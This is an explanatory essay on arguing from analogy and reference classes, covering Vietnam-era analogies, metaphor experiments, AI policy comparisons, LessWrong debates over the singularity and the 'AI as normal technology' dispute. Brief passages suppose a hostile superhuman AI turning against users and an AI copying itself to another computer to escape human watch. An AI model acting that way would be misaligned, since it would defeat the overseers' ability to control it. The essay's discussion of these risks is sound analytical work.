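In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used newly declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study the American decision to intervene in Vietnam. Khong argues that three analogies can explain the officials' choices: Korea, the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. On this account, officials used the analogies to work out what was happening and what to do, as well as to justify their decisions to others.

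The three cases supported different policies. Munich was an argument against concessions, and Johnson used it that way in public. Dien Bien Phu was an obvious argument for staying out. In Korea, the United States had fought to stop a communist advance, but China had then entered the war, so an official who had Korea in mind could favor sending troops to Vietnam and also oppose attacks that might bring China in. *Washington Deterred* argues that fear of Chinese intervention kept officials from even considering options that might have won the war.

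Ease of recall can't fully explain which analogy prevailed. Dien Bien Phu was about as recent as Korea and had happened in Vietnam, yet the United States sent troops. Officials must have had some other reason to give it less weight. They may have believed that American forces would succeed where French ones had failed, or they may have disliked the conclusion that they should stay out. Historians also can't rerun 1965 without the analogies, and the same officials, with the same fears about communism, might have sent troops even if nobody had mentioned Munich.

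### Beasts, viruses and presidents

A comparison can also influence an audience that didn't choose it. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky published experiments in which people read about crime in a city, described as either a "beast" or a "virus", and recommended what to do about it. As Maas recounts in the review for the Institute for Law & AI, the beast version led people to recommend law-and-order policies, while the virus version led them to put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. A majority of those who read the virus version still preferred law and order, but it was a smaller majority than among those who read the beast version.

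The effect may also be fragile. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in 2014 that included a version of the text with no metaphor for crime, and found no difference between the framings.

Political arguments from history have had mixed results too. Blair and colleagues judge that, on balance, earlier studies found weak effects or none. In one study in Chile, comparing police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to support it, such as left-wing citizens.

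Blair and colleagues then ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a foreign policy decision, and in some versions the president justified it with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy increased the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with versions without one. Analogies did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice.

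That last comparison suggests that if a speech likening AI to nuclear weapons wins some support for inspections, the audience may be responding mostly to hearing any reason at all. An engineer's explanation of how the inspections would work might have won as much support. Since 7.4 points can decide a close vote, politicians have a motive to use analogies whether or not they think the analogies are good.

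### Metaphors in technology policy

Maas describes five stages at which comparisons can affect a technology and the law around it: invention, academic study, the political agenda, the design of policy, and the work of legislatures and courts. The review uses historical cases for each stage.

Some scholars think the phrase "computer on wheels" helped at the stage of invention by keeping engineers and investors interested in electric cars in the early 2000s, after General Motors canceled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that might think, and the Academy of Sciences didn't recognize the label "AI" until 1987. A comparison can also affect which experts study a technology's effects. Likening computer code to legal text, for example,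 attracted legal scholars, who asked what the code meant for society.

Comparisons also affect which dangers politicians take up. Campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines focused on the gruesome injuries these weapons cause, which seems to have helped them, but the same approach worked less well against "killer robots". A comparison can also hide part of the problem when officials design a policy. If they think of AI as a product, they may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, or harms to basic rights that don't look like injuries to a consumer.

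Lawyers openly fight over comparisons. In lawsuits against the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics of that description instead compared a system to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A collage maker who reuses other people's pictures may need permission, whereas someone who only measures them probably doesn't. Here a judge can at least check whether the system stores copies, which is one of the facts behind the comparison.

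Some comparisons make it explicit who the speaker wants in charge. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation contrasts calls for "a Food and Drug Administration for AI" with calls for "a Motion Picture Association of America for AI". The Food and Drug Administration is a government agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them, while the Motion Picture Association is a film industry body that rates its own members' films.

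Showing that the comparison caused the policy is harder in these cases. According to The Regulatory Review, Maas argues that the American military's use of the word "cyberspace" helped justify its role in computer security. The word made the internet sound like another place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space, and the Pentagon later got a Cyber Command. But a military that already wanted this role would also have had good reason to adopt the word, so we can't tell from this history which came first.

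### What the public compares AI to

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed roughly a thousand Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. They also said how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. After removing answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors from 12 months of data, which they sorted into 20 groups, including AI as a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

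The researchers then used language models to score how human and how warm each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, human-likeness scores rose by 34 percent and warmth scores by 41 percent. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, notes that the version published in Communications Psychology in January 2026 also reports that people came to see AI as less competent.

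The metaphors and the scores together accounted for 21 percent of the variation in trust in AI and 18 percent in willingness to use it. "God", "brain" and "thief" were among the best predictors, and people who called AI a thief trusted it less. This is a substantial link for a one-line answer, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The survey also can't show that metaphors change attitudes. An illustrator who thinks AI companies stole her drawings will distrust AI and call it a thief, even if the metaphor didn't cause her distrust. An experiment that assigned metaphors at random, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky's did for crime, would be better evidence. The survey measured trust and use rather than support for particular laws, and a person who trusts a chatbot with recipes may still want the government to license its maker.

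Some comparisons matter more directly to law because they affect who seems responsible. *Metaphors for AI* describes a 2025 paper by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch on AI that helps radiologists read scans. They argue that calling the system an "assistant" or "ally" suggests it can bear moral responsibility, which lets the people involved avoid some of theirs. If the system is seen as a "tool", the radiologist remains responsible for a missed tumor.

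### Honest memory or deliberate choice

A speaker who uses a bad comparison may have made an honest mistake, choosing the first case that came to mind because it seemed to fit. Or the speaker may have decided on the conclusion first and then looked for a past case to support it. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes political actors who do this, using lessons from history to win support for policies they favor for other reasons. It gives the example of supporters of military intervention who rewrote the history of Vietnam as a war the United States could have won.

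We can't tell from a comparison alone whether someone chose it out of self-interest or because it came to mind first. An arms control expert may sincerely think of nuclear treaties when asked about AI, because treaties are what the expert knows best. But the comparison also puts arms control experts in charge, so a critic could easily mistake ordinary memory for self-interest.

Private records help show whether officials used a comparison to think or to persuade. If they relied on it in confidential memos before making a decision, it was probably part of their thinking, whereas a comparison that first appears in a speech after the decision was more likely meant to persuade. Khong's declassified documents are therefore valuable, but they aren't conclusive, because officials also write memos to win over their colleagues.

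Another test is to see what happens when the comparison fails. Suppose a campaigner wants international inspections of AI because inspections worked for uranium, and then learns that computer chips are much harder to track. If the campaigner had honestly relied on the comparison, this news should make inspections seem less promising. A campaigner who at once offers a different comparison for the same inspections, with undiminished confidence, probably never depended on the first one. (It is also possible that the campaigner had several good reasons from the start, so it helps to ask for them in advance.)

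Whether people use the same comparison consistently also helps show why they chose it. Suppose a company tells a court that its chatbot is like a search engine, which might protect it from lawsuits, but tells customers that the chatbot is a creative writer. Both descriptions could be partly true, but if the company switches whenever its interests change, memory is a poor explanation for its choice of comparison.

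An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. Researchers could pay some participants to argue for strict regulation of a fictional technology and others to argue against it. They would then ask everyone in private which past technology was most similar, and reward answers that matched a neutral panel's. If the two groups argued from different cases but gave the same answers in private, they had chosen their public comparisons deliberately. If their private answers also differed, arguing for a conclusion had changed which technology they sincerely believed was most similar.

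A person who is honestly stuck on one memory may only need to see other cases to correct a bad comparison, since Gentner's students recognized a sound match when they had both stories in front of them. But showing more cases to someone who chooses them for effect mostly gives them more to pick from.

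## Reference class tennis: disputes in which each side brings its own class

In November 2009, members of the online forum LessWrong were discussing how an outsider can tell which scientists to trust. The pseudonymous taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, suggested finding out which side is mainstream, because mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. But the suggestion depends on the choice of class. Climate scientists look trustworthy as members of "mainstream science", and much less so as members of "politicized science" or "scientists who predict doom". (Whether carbon dioxide warms the planet doesn't depend on any of these classes.)

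One reader gave the simpler example of meeting a bear, which is both a land mammal, most of which are harmless, and a carnivorous predator, most of which are dangerous. taw replied that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so as a class they are safer than land mammals, but that animals bigger than a person tend to be quite dangerous. Everyone in the thread presumably knew to stay away from bears and hadn't learned it by choosing among these classes.

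Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, commented that a remarkable number of such disputes end in "a game of reference class tennis", with no shared test to decide between the rival classes. Three months later, he explained the term with a three-sided dispute in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010).

### Three classes for the singularity

The dispute was about the *singularity*, by which Yudkowsky meant an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at designing AI, so it can improve itself again.

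taw had put belief in the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. By taw's count, none of these beliefs had ever come true, so nothing of the sort would happen this time either.

Even if the count is right, the probability isn't zero. After no successes in 100 cases, the rule of succession gives 1/102, or about 1 percent. Other readers disputed the count, because farming and the Industrial Revolution did bring new worlds. taw could answer that the class consists of predictions and that presumably nobody predicted farming.

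The economist Robin Hanson used past transitions to much faster growth as his reference class. Yudkowsky's post gives Hanson's figures, and the speed-ups in the last column are calculated from them.

| Period of growth | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters (population) | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
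| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry (economic output) | about 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 57 times |

Hanson had described the most recent transition in *Economics of the Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. World output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and then the doubling time fell to about 15 years within a few centuries.

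If the next transition speeds up growth as much as the earlier ones did, the economy will double every three to fourteen weeks. Hanson's estimate, as Yudkowsky reports it, was one to two weeks. Hanson also inferred from the earlier transitions that the gains would be fairly widely shared, and that no AI built in a basement would take over the world. This is a lot to infer from four cases, especially as the series starts with the size of brains and ends with the size of the economy.

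Yudkowsky offered a third class, changes in the kind of process that designs things. Its two earlier members were the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, which works very differently from evolution. This class implies that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will be far too conservative. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself very fast in one place, rather than the whole economy to speed up together.

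Each class would look like the right one if its prediction came true. If there were a sudden, local intelligence explosion, people would say that AI had resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had resembled farming, and if nothing happened, the failed prophecies. This doesn't help anyone choose a class beforehand, which is why Yudkowsky disliked reference class tennis, including his own use of it.

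Yudkowsky objected even more to the claim that a forecaster who has found a class should stop there. The evidence for that advice came from students predicting when they would finish their homework. He compared those forecasts to drawing another ball from a barrel after already drawing many. The method's success with homework doesn't show that a forecaster should ignore everything about AI except four growth rates.

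### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the argument, because he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case for the singularity and his answers had gone well beyond one projection.

Hanson holds that the inside and outside views differ only in degree. Both use abstractions (simplified categories such as "growth rate" or "intelligence"), and the important question is how well grounded these are. Outside views tend to rely on surface features that are widely known to be useful, while inside views rely on less visible features and longer chains of inference. Hanson mainly criticized Yudkowsky for choosing poor abstractions.

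Yudkowsky asked how anyone could continue the discussion once Hanson had said that his abstractions were closer to the surface. He suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and seeing how much they still implied about AI. Hanson suggested comparing the abstractions openly, with Yudkowsky explaining what details "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why it is safe to leave them out, and how well other people had done using those terms. Yudkowsky had no objection.

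This was progress, because both sides can examine a track record. But another such dispute soon arose in the same thread, this time about aliens. Hanson said that the obvious outside view of meeting aliens is the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances, and conclude that advanced aliens will be extremely peaceful. He suspected that people in such cases look for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

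### The Google Maps comparison

In 2012 Yudkowsky had a similar exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky thought developers could make advanced AI safer by building it as a tool that gives advice and leaves the decisions to people. His example was Google Maps. It doesn't think like a person, and most drivers wouldn't understand a printout of its calculations, but it shows its proposed route on a map they can inspect.

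According to Karnofsky, software developers have repeatedly made strange calculations understandable by building a program, looking at what it does and improving it, and they rarely prove in advance that it is safe. He asked why advanced AI should be different.

In reply, Yudkowsky cited the program that won a contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, so it was hard to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected its builders had good ways of seeing what it was doing. Another reader brought up encryption software and the space shuttle's navigation system, whose developers do try to prove their programs are safe before running them.

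Yudkowsky then listed three marks of reference class tennis:

1. There are many possible classes, and everyone in the dispute has a different favorite.
2. The new case differs from the listed cases more than they differ from one another.
3. People cite the class in a way that discourages further argument.

The comparison with Google Maps clearly has the first mark. Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who had put advanced AI in the class of software that gives advice. Hanson's favorite class was economic revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred technologies that improve exponentially, as computer chips have. But this mark is weak evidence against anyone's class, because it would also appear if one person picked the right class and nine others each picked a different wrong one.

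Yudkowsky also thought the comparison had the second mark. Google Maps and Yelp, a site for finding restaurants, are much more like each other than either is like an advanced AI. He added that plenty of software doesn't give advice, so Karnofsky might have defined the class to suit his conclusion.

But how different two things are depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Suppose a vet has to estimate how much a wolf eats and has only dogs' feeding records. A wolf is closer in size to a German shepherd than a Chihuahua is to a Great Dane, so the dogs are a reasonable class. If the vet wants to know whether the wolf will be safe around children, the same dogs are a bad class, because they all come from lines bred to live with people.

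Karnofsky wanted to predict whether users could understand and check an AI's advice. Google Maps is reassuring on this point because a driver who follows a bad route finds out within the hour, but a government that follows an AI's economic plan might not find out for ten years that the plan was bad, and might never learn what another plan would have achieved. This is a better objection to the comparison than the general remark that advanced AI is unlike Yelp, because it concerns whether users can check the advice.

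The third mark hardly fits Karnofsky. Yudkowsky, who said he would have to look up the exact words, thought Karnofsky had used the comparison to close off discussion a little, but less than Hanson had. But Karnofsky had invited more argument by asking for examples of existing programs that developers couldn't make safe by trying them out.

### Objections to the term

One reader pointed out that the second and third marks make being wrong part of the definition. Someone who makes a sound comparison and stays open to objections isn't playing reference class tennis, however many rival classes there are. So accusing people of it means saying they are wrong, which the accuser still has to show. Another reader thought the term was simply a slur on the other side's argument.

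Karnofsky said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful "what you call 'reference class tennis'" could be. He evidently meant the practice of arguing from past cases, which he considered worthwhile. A neutral definition avoids this confusion by requiring only that a dispute have rival classes and no shared test. It doesn't imply that either side's class is bad.

One reader made a sharper objection, that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too. The reader argued that by insisting on discussing the details of advanced AI, Yudkowsky was in effect putting it in the class of "things that people understand best by looking at details", and called this a way to score an ace while pretending not to be on the court. Yudkowsky retorted, "And atheism is a religion, and bald is a hair color," implying that declining to use a reference class is not a way of using one.

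The retort is right about looking at details, since a mechanic who opens the hood isn't comparing the car with other cars. But the mechanic's confidence in the diagnosis should depend on how often such diagnoses have been correct in past cases. If people who reason in detail about technologies that don't exist yet are usually wrong, Yudkowsky needs a reason to think he will do better.

### Is AI a normal technology?

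The best-known recent dispute of this kind began in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in a class with electricity and the internet, and they call such technologies normal even when they transform society. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. In slides about the work, Narayanan says he expects the transformation to take decades.

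The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster change, replied later that year with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected that within two to ten years AI would begin to improve itself and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of its limits would no longer matter.

Much of the dispute is about how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Safety is one reason people are slow to adopt newer methods. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

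The AI Futures Project answered that the pace of adoption depends on the most eager users, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It attributed this adoption to AI being general and somewhat humanlike, so that a lawyer can consult it as easily as they would consult a paralegal.

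Both sets of facts can be true. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis alarm while its doctors already ask chatbots about patients. The two sides also measure adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Neither side needs a reference class to decide which measure matters for a particular question, such as how soon paralegals will lose their jobs.

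Each side also has its own comparison for how fast machines can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from large numbers of crashes. The AI Futures Project points to teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months. Driving can therefore be learned without decades of practice, but that doesn't establish how soon engineers will build a machine that learns from so few examples.

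Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, but for the risk of an AI catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "there is no useful reference class". They can consistently rely on electricity when predicting the speed of change and reject every comparison when predicting disaster. Offices may adopt AI slowly for the same reasons that factories adopted electric motors slowly, but we can't learn from electricity whether a very capable AI would turn against its users.

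But lacking a reference class doesn't make the risk small. Readers of an earlier essay by the two authors observed that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would do more harm than good.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar point with Covid-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" expected the world to stay much as it was, because it usually does. The growthers were right, but one success doesn't show that they usually are, and the Project also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a warning that came to nothing. The base-raters had also chosen a strange reference class, ordinary months. If they had looked at earlier outbreaks of contagious respiratory viruses, they would have found several pandemics.

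In 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* continued the dispute by suggesting that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence about AI. After a reader pointed out overlap with the AI Futures Project's reply, the writer agreed in the comments that there was a great deal, and found it interesting to see some of the same points with a year's new evidence.

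Other writers have proposed further reference classes. The title of *Understanding AI as a social technology* offers an alternative to both camps. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* imagines future machines with conscious minds, and says that people haven't dealt with anything comparable since the Neanderthals died out.

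### What each class recommends

Aalborg University in Denmark assigns Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in a course. It tells students that the essay matters for Denmark because the country can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

The choice isn't quite so simple, because people who agree on the class can still want different regulatory strategies.

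| Who recommends it | Regulatory strategy | Point of control |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience: many separate defenses against misuse and accidents | The places where an attack or failure would do its damage |
| Ali | Rules like those for railroads and utilities | A few companies that sell computing power |
| AI Futures Project | Alignment: making sure that AI doesn't want to harm people | The goals of the AI itself |
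| Supporters of nonproliferation | Limits on who can obtain the most capable AI | A single chokepoint |

Narayanan and Kapoor use fraudulent email to show how resilience works. Preventing people from writing such messages would also hinder honest ones, they argue, so the best defenses are spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. The AI Futures Project accepts that such measures help against ordinary criminals, but thinks a hostile superhuman AI would be more like a hostile national intelligence service. Good passwords won't stop an adversary like that, so the project thinks it is better to avoid having one. It therefore sees human control of AI as a way to gain time while researchers work on alignment.

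Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI is normal but recommends much stricter regulation of business than the word "normal" might suggest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the cloud computing market and can favor some AI companies over others. When railroads carried 90 percent of American coal, lawmakers regulated their prices. Ali recommends the same kind of remedy for the cloud companies, such as a duty to treat customers equally and, if necessary, breaking them up.

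Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues for resilience over nonproliferation. It calls nonproliferation brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint, and warns that governments that neglect resilience now may have to take more drastic and less effective measures later. Downes, in a summary, lists three further objections to drastic measures: they restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. The main counterargument is that resilience requires action from every hospital, bank and water plant, while a chokepoint may involve only a handful of companies.

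That argument depends on how long a chokepoint would last and whether thousands of organizations would improve their defenses in time, not on whether AI is normal. The sequel also reports that many readers accept the comparison with normal technologies for AI's economic effects but not for its safety. These readers recognize that a reference class can be good for one forecast and bad for another.

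### "AI is different"

In 2026 a critic of the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk argued that its supporters can escape any comparison by saying that AI is different. If someone says that people have controlled other people for millennia, supporters answer that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If someone says that a shortage of computing power will slow AI down, supporters answer that a smarter system would find a way around it.

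The critic objects that nothing could count against this answer. The system doesn't exist yet, so evidence about present systems doesn't apply to it. Nobody has specified what it can do, so people who give this answer can always say it differs in whatever way their argument requires. The critic thinks this explains why well-informed people who know the same facts can put the chance of disaster at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

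The charge is fair when "different" means only "much smarter", but it is weaker against someone who names the difference and explains why it matters. For example, if a prison relies on guards watching the inmates, an AI's ability to copy itself to another computer, which people can test, is a specific reason to doubt that prisons are a good precedent.

A reader of the critic's post argued that the old record is weak evidence about AI. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but nobody had described how they could, and the reader thought the mechanism was much clearer for AI. The reader still thought history was a good guide to how quickly AI would spread through the economy.

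The critic also had a reference class, that of philosophical arguments about what must happen, which have a poor record. The revolutionaries of Tsarist Russia, for example, debated the future intensely but missed what later turned out to matter most for economic development. Supporters of the case for AI risk can reply that their arguments belong with the physicists' early warnings about nuclear weapons, which reopens the dispute over which class applies.

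Some people who warn of AI doom use a reference class to make their confidence look modest. They say that a 95 percent chance of doom is no more extreme than a 5 percent chance, because a more intelligent species has changed the world every time one has appeared. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant who shares their worry advised them to stop. He or she argued that listeners who have mostly heard about the end of the world from cranks and scammers will put the speaker in that class, and that a clever choice of class will only make them more suspicious. Another participant agreed that such caution is reasonable for some people in some situations, but objected to presenting it as the right way for everyone to reason about AI.

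### Changing the rules of the game

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed that people stop using the phrase because it covered at least eight different things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. People even disagreed about whether one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was an outside view or an inside view.

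Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. The rest benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting studies. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" should therefore say what they mean, such as "this sounds too weird to me", so that everyone can see how much evidence there is.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling their analogies "reference class forecasting". Other critics thought a ban was excessive. One reviewer found the distinction between the two views very useful and would only have asked people to be more specific. Another reader suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are several. Clearer language helps, but it wouldn't have ended the dispute about the singularity, because taw and Hanson had both named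 their classes precisely.

A second proposal, from a reader in the 2009 discussion, is to look at cases that belong to all the proposed classes. This works for bears, because there are plenty of large carnivorous land mammals and most are dangerous. For AI it raises the same problem as the case of Jones, the Texan philosopher, because no past technology belongs to all the proposed classes.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute, recommended combining several models and reference classes and adjusting the result. Suppose the estimates from three classes for the chance of an intelligence explosion this century are 1, 30 and 90 percent. The simple average is 40 percent. A forecaster who gives the first class 80 percent of the weight, and the others 10 percent each, gets 13 percent. If the last class gets 80 percent of the weight instead, the weighted average is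 75 percent.

Combining classes keeps a forecaster from relying on a single bad one, but the two sides can still argue about the weights or add more classes. If a skeptic splits the failed prophecies into religious, political and technological ones, each with a 1 percent chance, the simple average of the five classes falls from 40 to 25 percent without any new evidence. Another reader in the 2009 thread said that forecasters must allow for overlap between classes. Kokotajlo adds that the research on good forecasters does not recommend choosing weights by intuition. Weather forecasters can weight their models by how well each did last year, but forecasters of a singularity have no past cases to test their classes against.

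A commenter made a third proposal in response to a post by Matthew Barnett that criticized most analogies about AI risk. Barnett had shown that many alarming analogies can be matched by equally easy reassuring ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, has compared AI to ballpoint pens. The commenter suggested treating analogies as weak evidence that models and good reference classes override. On this view, people may answer one analogy with another, but they should do it briefly and then discuss how each resembles AI and how it differs. The commenter considered a reference class good to the extent that it is uncontroversial and therefore hard to play reference class tennis with.

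This is sensible advice for a conversation, and it would have quickly brought Karnofsky and Yudkowsky to the question of whether users can check an AI's advice. But a detailed model can be worse than a rough analogy if its assumptions are wrong. And if only uncontroversial classes count, a company that dislikes a comparison can weaken it just by disputing it.

### Reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky's remedy was to stop comparing and look at how the thing in dispute works. In *The Weak Inside View*, he admitted that detailed plans make poor forecasts, so he recommended only vague predictions about large changes. For example, he might predict that an AI able to improve itself will at some point start improving much faster, without saying when or by how much.

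taw asked for evidence that such predictions are any better than chance, and believed that even a fairly bad reference class beats the best causal reasoning that people can realistically manage. Vagueness makes the question hard to answer. A student who predicts finishing on Friday is wrong by Saturday, while a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't fail on any particular day.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that his record is worse than its writer had realized. That is a reason to trust his predictions less, but it doesn't show which step in his argument about AI is mistaken.

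Causal reasoning also requires knowledge that most people don't have. Another participant in the 2009 thread imagined a bright sixteen-year-old trying to work out how many protons a gold atom has. The student couldn't do the experiments, so if a well-funded group insisted on 78 instead of 79, the student would have to judge which people to believe. Yudkowsky replied that the student could at least ask whose reports of experiments are trustworthy. A legislator voting on an AI law is in much the same position, except that the experts on AI disagree.

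The two methods work better together than either side suggests. A causal account identifies which features of an old case matter, and past cases show whether accounts of that kind tend to be right. For example, someone who expects AI to spread slowly because hospitals are cautious can look at how quickly hospitals adopted earlier software and check whether doctors needed the hospital's permission to use that software.

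Some predictions in the AI dispute are also testable without waiting for an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why forecasting ability should stop at the human level. Contests that give people and AI systems the same questions can test this without either side first accepting the other's reference class.

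Hanson suggested addressing the wider question of which method to trust by collecting old forecasts about science and technology, recording how each forecaster reasoned, and counting who was right. Such a collection could show whether taw's doubts about causal reasoning are justified. Whoever builds it will first have to decide which old forecasts are similar enough to forecasts about AI.

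## The noncentral fallacy: judging an untypical case by the typical one

Two people who agree on the reference class can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the new case may be an unusual member. In 2012 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this mistake the *noncentral fallacy* and nominated it as the worst argument in the world. In his definition, which *Defending the non-central fallacy* quotes, someone argues that because X belongs to a category whose typical member "gives us a certain emotional reaction", we should react to X in the same way, even though X isn't a *central*, or typical, member.

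In Alexander's main example, an opponent of a proposed statue of Martin Luther King objects that King was a criminal. This is true, since King knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest and wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in a cell. But the typical criminal is a mugger or a bank robber, and we condemn muggers because they are greedy, prey on innocent people and make society worse for everyone else. None of this applies to King. He did break a law, but that is not the main reason people dislike muggers.

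If King's admirers reply that he was not a criminal, the argument shifts from the statue to the meaning of "criminal", and on the ordinary meaning the opponent is right. Alexander's own answer, that King was the good kind of criminal, is accurate but sounds silly, especially in a debate where nobody has time to explain it. King's admirers could give a fuller answer by explaining what is wrong with typical criminals and pointing out that it doesn't apply to him.

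### Feelings and features

Alexander also gave a definition that leaves out emotion, in which someone judges X as if it had the features of the category's typical member when it doesn't.

Either version of the fallacy can occur without the other. A city councillor may know that King wasn't greedy and still feel as uneasy about honoring him as he would about honoring a typical criminal. A shopkeeper may feel no dislike for a job applicant whose only offense was marching without a permit, but still assume that he will steal from the till because he associates a criminal record with theft.

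The version about features is more useful for technology because it covers forecasts as well as moral judgments. It also covers good features. One reader of Alexander's essay suggested the slogan "Abortion is a medical procedure", which is true and reassuring but leaves out everything the two sides disagree about.

Sometimes X does share a bad feature with the typical member but has a benefit that the typical member lacks. Alexander's example is "Taxation is theft." A tax collector, like a burglar, takes money from people who may not have agreed to it, but the tax may pay for a fire department. Some of the dislike may then be deserved, but it is a mistake not to weigh the benefit as well.

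### The probability behind it

Suppose a category has 1,000 members, and 950 of them have feature F. Fifty of the 1,000 members carry a mark *m*, and only 5 of those 50 have F.

| | Have F | Lack F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mark *m* | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Without mark *m* | 945 | 5 | 950 |
| All members | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If you know only that something belongs to the category, the chance that it has F is 950/1,000, or 95 percent. Once you know that it has the mark *m*, the chance is 5/50, or 10 percent. In King's case, F might be "broke the law for personal gain" and *m* might be "broke it openly and accepted arrest". A person who knows about the mark and still answers 95 percent is ignoring information that should lower their estimate to 10 percent.

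The mark changes the probability of F this much because 90 percent of the members without F carry it, compared with about half a percent of the members with F, a ratio of 171 to 1. The odds in favor of F start at 19 to 1, and dividing 19 by 171 gives odds of 1 to 9, which is the same 10 percent probability.

The general rule "members of this category have F" still holds for 99.5 percent of the unmarked members. People who rely on it will rarely be wrong, so they have little reason to notice that 45 of its 50 exceptions are of the same kind.

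But an unusual member isn't necessarily an exception. If the mark had nothing to do with F, 47 or 48 of the 50 marked members would have F, and 95 percent would remain a good estimate. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* (Strößner, 2021) gives the example of blind ravens, which are unusual but presumably black, because blindness has nothing to do with feather color. Albino ravens are also unusual, but nobody should expect them to be black.

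To show that an argument commits the noncentral fallacy, a critic has to name a difference between the untypical case and the typical one and show that it affects the feature in question. With ravens, the critic can count how many of those with the difference also have the feature. With a new technology, there may be no other cases with the difference to count, so the critic has to explain how it would change the outcome.

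### What makes a member typical

Alexander's argument assumes that people broadly agree on which members of a category are typical, and for everyday objects they do. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked 209 students to rate how well 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including vehicles, weapons and fruit, fit their idea of the category. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* reports a correlation of at least 0.97 between the average ratings from two random halves of the students.

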